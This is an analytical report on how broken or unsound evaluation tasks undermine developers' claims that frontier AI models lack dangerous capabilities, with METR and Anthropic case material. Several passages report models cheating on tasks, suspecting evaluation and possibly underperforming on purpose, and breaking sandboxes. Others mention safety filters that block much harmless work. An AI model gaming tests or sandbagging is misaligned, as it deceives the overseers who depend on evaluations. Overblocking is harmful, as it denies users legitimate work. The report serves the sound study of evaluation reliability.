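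Barrett and colleagues also wrote a checklist of possible defeaters for cyber inability arguments. For evaluations, developers should ask whether a test's designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question, whether anyone has sought evidence against the safety claim, and how the method compares with independent baselines. In one example, a developer notices that a task is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one. If the task was difficult because it was broken, this would remove it without anyone learning that it was broken.

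None of the questions is about whether correct work would pass. The closest is about the reliability of the evaluation method, but a developer could answer it by comparing average scores, without reading any failed runs. More direct questions would be whether someone other than the task's author has passed each task using the same instructions and tools as the model, and whether the checker accepts a second correct solution.

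Small doubts about the tasks can matter a great deal because they add to doubts about the rest of the argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of the argument, about how quickly a developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part, assuming the parts are independent and all necessary. This fragment involves no capability tests, but the same arithmetic applies to fragments that do. If the developer added an eighth part, that the tasks are sound, and was 90% confident in it, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 86%.

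Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very difficult to reach. They also had 50 copies of a language model estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates for the two defeaters about tasks were 66% and 68%. The copies gave consistent estimates, but they can share a mistake, so these numbers are a poor guide to any particular suite.

### METR's upper bounds, from o1-preview onwards

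METR was left with this kind of doubt in 2024, after it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on its autonomy and AI research suites. Neither model exceeded the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models reasoned well, small changes to the scaffold had substantially improved their performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

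Such failures can come from a poor scaffold as well as from broken tasks. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which tested o1 later that year, called their results a preliminary and partial assessment of the model's capabilities, and wrote that judging the risk would require evidence their evaluation didn't cover.

By late 2025, METR was measuring how much such failures mattered. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it manually reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine, but others occurred because a task was ambiguous or assumed something the agent didn't have. METR identified seven problematic tasks in its suite of 170 and recalculated the time horizon without them.

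| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without the seven problematic tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| All tasks, counting cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Best agent's result on each task, all tasks | about 10 hours |
| Best agent's result on each task, without the seven | 15 hours 35 minutes |

Removing 4% of the tasks raised the model's horizon by 28%. The new estimate was still well inside the original confidence interval of 75 minutes to almost six hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by about as much, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR expected removing other spurious failures to raise the estimate further. It also called the procedure highly biased, because its staff had investigated only failures.

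To estimate the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result any tested agent achieved on each task. This ceiling was about a third lower with the seven tasks included than without them. METR considers both ceilings too high because they credit the imaginary agent with the other agents' luckiest results. Even so, the difference suggests that a few broken tasks can limit what a suite can detect in a very strong model, while affecting the conclusion about a weaker one much less.

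METR kept its judgment that the model posed low risk. In 2024 it had declined to set a bound because it didn't know how much fixable failures were lowering measured capability, but this time it had a rough estimate. It lost that confidence again in June 2026 because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

### Where inability claims still carry weight

OpenAI has already declared that GPT-6 Astra has Critical cyber capability, so false failures can no longer lead the company to overlook it. If that finding is wrong, something made the model look more capable than it is. Developers still make inability claims about AI research and about biological and chemical weapons, and they vary widely in how much they rely on automated tasks.

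Anthropic now relies largely on people's judgment to assess whether its models can automate AI research. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, meaning the model did about as well as the tests could measure. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. A wrong answer key has little effect on such a survey, because staff can judge the model on their own work. But the sample is small, and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model. If they know the test scores, broken tasks could still influence their answers.

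In June, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below the level of the company's human engineers and on the expected trend of improvement, and said METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Checking a model against the trend gives some protection against isolated defects, because a model that suddenly scored too low would stand out, but less against defects that have always been in the suite and lower every model's score.

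Anthropic uses the level CB-1 for help with known biological or chemical weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and described the CB-2 finding as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

The system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, illustrates the evidence behind such a judgment. Anthropic lists expert red teaming and two uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It also lists several automated evaluations for CB-1, but only one for CB-2. If that test had a faulty checker, the experts and the trials could still reveal the capability, but there would be no second automated result to expose the fault.

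Some claims about a model's capabilities depend on comparing it with another model. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 does not advance the company's capability frontier, and it placed the model below the thresholds partly because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Anthropic similarly described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Broken tasks weaken these claims less, because an unsolvable task lowers both models' scores and rarely reverses their order. The comparison would fail if a defect affected only the new model, for instance because the harness mishandled its messages. It also depends on the stronger model having been judged correctly.

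In other arguments, inability is one claim among several. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight claims about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how the models tend to behave and whether safeguards would prevent harm. If broken tests undermined the first claim, the argument would depend more on the other claims. Among the limitations of this assessment, Anthropic lists the possibility that the models' covert capabilities are stronger than it believes.

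Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has placed less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card. One broken task is therefore less likely to decide the outcome, but outsiders may find it harder to tell how much any one score counted. The *Risk Report* also lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, so "below the threshold" may have meant something different in September than in June.

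Even a failure on a sound task may be weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, and repairing the task would not reveal this.

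Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models and regulators could block their release. Under such a law, if a dangerous model failed a test only because the task was broken, that result could help it gain official clearance. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. If that access included private task suites, they could run the reference solutions and read the failed attempts.

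### Rewriting a weak claim

Suppose a developer claims that a model is below a threshold of 50% success on hard tasks of a certain kind because it solved 0 of 5 such tasks. If all five tasks are sound and independent, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 45%, which narrowly supports the claim. If one of the tasks is broken, only four count, the bound rises to 53%, and the results no longer support the claim.

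The developer therefore has to find out which tasks work. In this invented example, testers check all five:

| Task | What the testers found | Does the failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An independent expert passed it | Yes |
| B | An independent expert passed it | Yes |
| C | The checker rejected an expert's correct answer, so the testers repaired it; the expert then passed and the model failed again | Yes |
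| D | The reference solution fails because a file is missing | No, the task is broken |
| E | The reference solution passes, but nobody else has tried the task | Not yet |

A defensible claim would be:

> The model failed all three hard tasks that an independent expert had passed with the same instructions and tools. At 95% confidence, its success rate on tasks of this kind is below 63%. Task D is broken and task E is unresolved, so neither counts. These results do not show that the model is below the 50% threshold.

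This is much weaker than the original, but the developer can see from it what to do next. If the testers supply the missing file for task D, an expert passes both D and E, and the model fails both, the bound returns to 45%. The developer would also have to report the number of attempts and the token budget for each task, and explain why these tasks resemble the harm. For a threshold of 10%, the developer would need at least 29 sound tasks, and the model would have to fail all of them.

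Finding 29 sound tasks is usually easier if they are not very hard, because people can pass them in a reasonable time. A developer would have a stronger argument if its model failed 29 tasks clearly easier than a real attack than if it failed five very hard ones. But the strongest models now pass most of these easier tasks, so the argument is hardest to make about the models that cause the most concern.

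### When a single defect is harmless

Developers can object that no sensible release decision depends on one task. They may, for example, have left a safety margin below the dangerous level. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left a large margin. METR projected that, at worst, on-trend OpenAI models might reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing. If removing the broken tasks raised that projection by the same 28%, it would be about 17 hours, still below 20.

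Such a margin can disappear quickly. By March 2026, METR had measured a 12-hour horizon on its revised suite for Claude Opus 4.6, another company's model. A 28% error that hardly mattered at under three hours would matter much more at 12 hours.

A developer can also work out how many broken tasks a margin allows for. If the true threshold is 50% and the developer adds safeguards once a model scores 40%, it will still catch every model above the threshold as long as no more than a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable. But no margin helps if all the relevant tasks are unsolvable, because every model will then score zero. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds to allow for attackers with better prompts, tools or training data than the testers. A margin set for that purpose may not be large enough to cover broken tasks as well.

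A second line of evidence helps if it could have revealed the capability without relying on the same tasks or software. Uplift trials and reports from daily use do this better than another automated suite run in the same harness. For its future risk assessments, METR (2025) plans to combine evidence from real-world impacts, capability evaluations and extrapolation with information from AI companies.

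Each of these has weaknesses. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that the company had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these assurances, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report.

METR also drew confidence from observed use. It had found that AI agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings, so it treated its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. This is a reasonable objection to worrying about every defect, because ordinary benchmark tasks may overstate a model's ability by more than broken ones understate it. However, observed use mostly shows what a model does for ordinary users with harmless aims, and a determined attacker might get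 much more out of it.

Developers can also avoid the problem by applying safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. Fable 5.2's filters, for example, block most biology research tasks and high-risk cyber work such as writing exploits. A mistaken finding that the model is below a threshold does less harm when people use it through those filters.

That caution can also stop harmless work. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

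Precaution works only if the safeguards match the capability the tests might have missed. Filters that stop a novice from making a known weapon may not be enough against a well-funded group trying to develop a new one. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such groups, and it also offers approved organisations Mythos models with fewer restrictions than Fable has. A developer that treats a model as CB-1 as a precaution still has to decide whether the model has reached CB-2, and a broken task can still mislead the developer about that.
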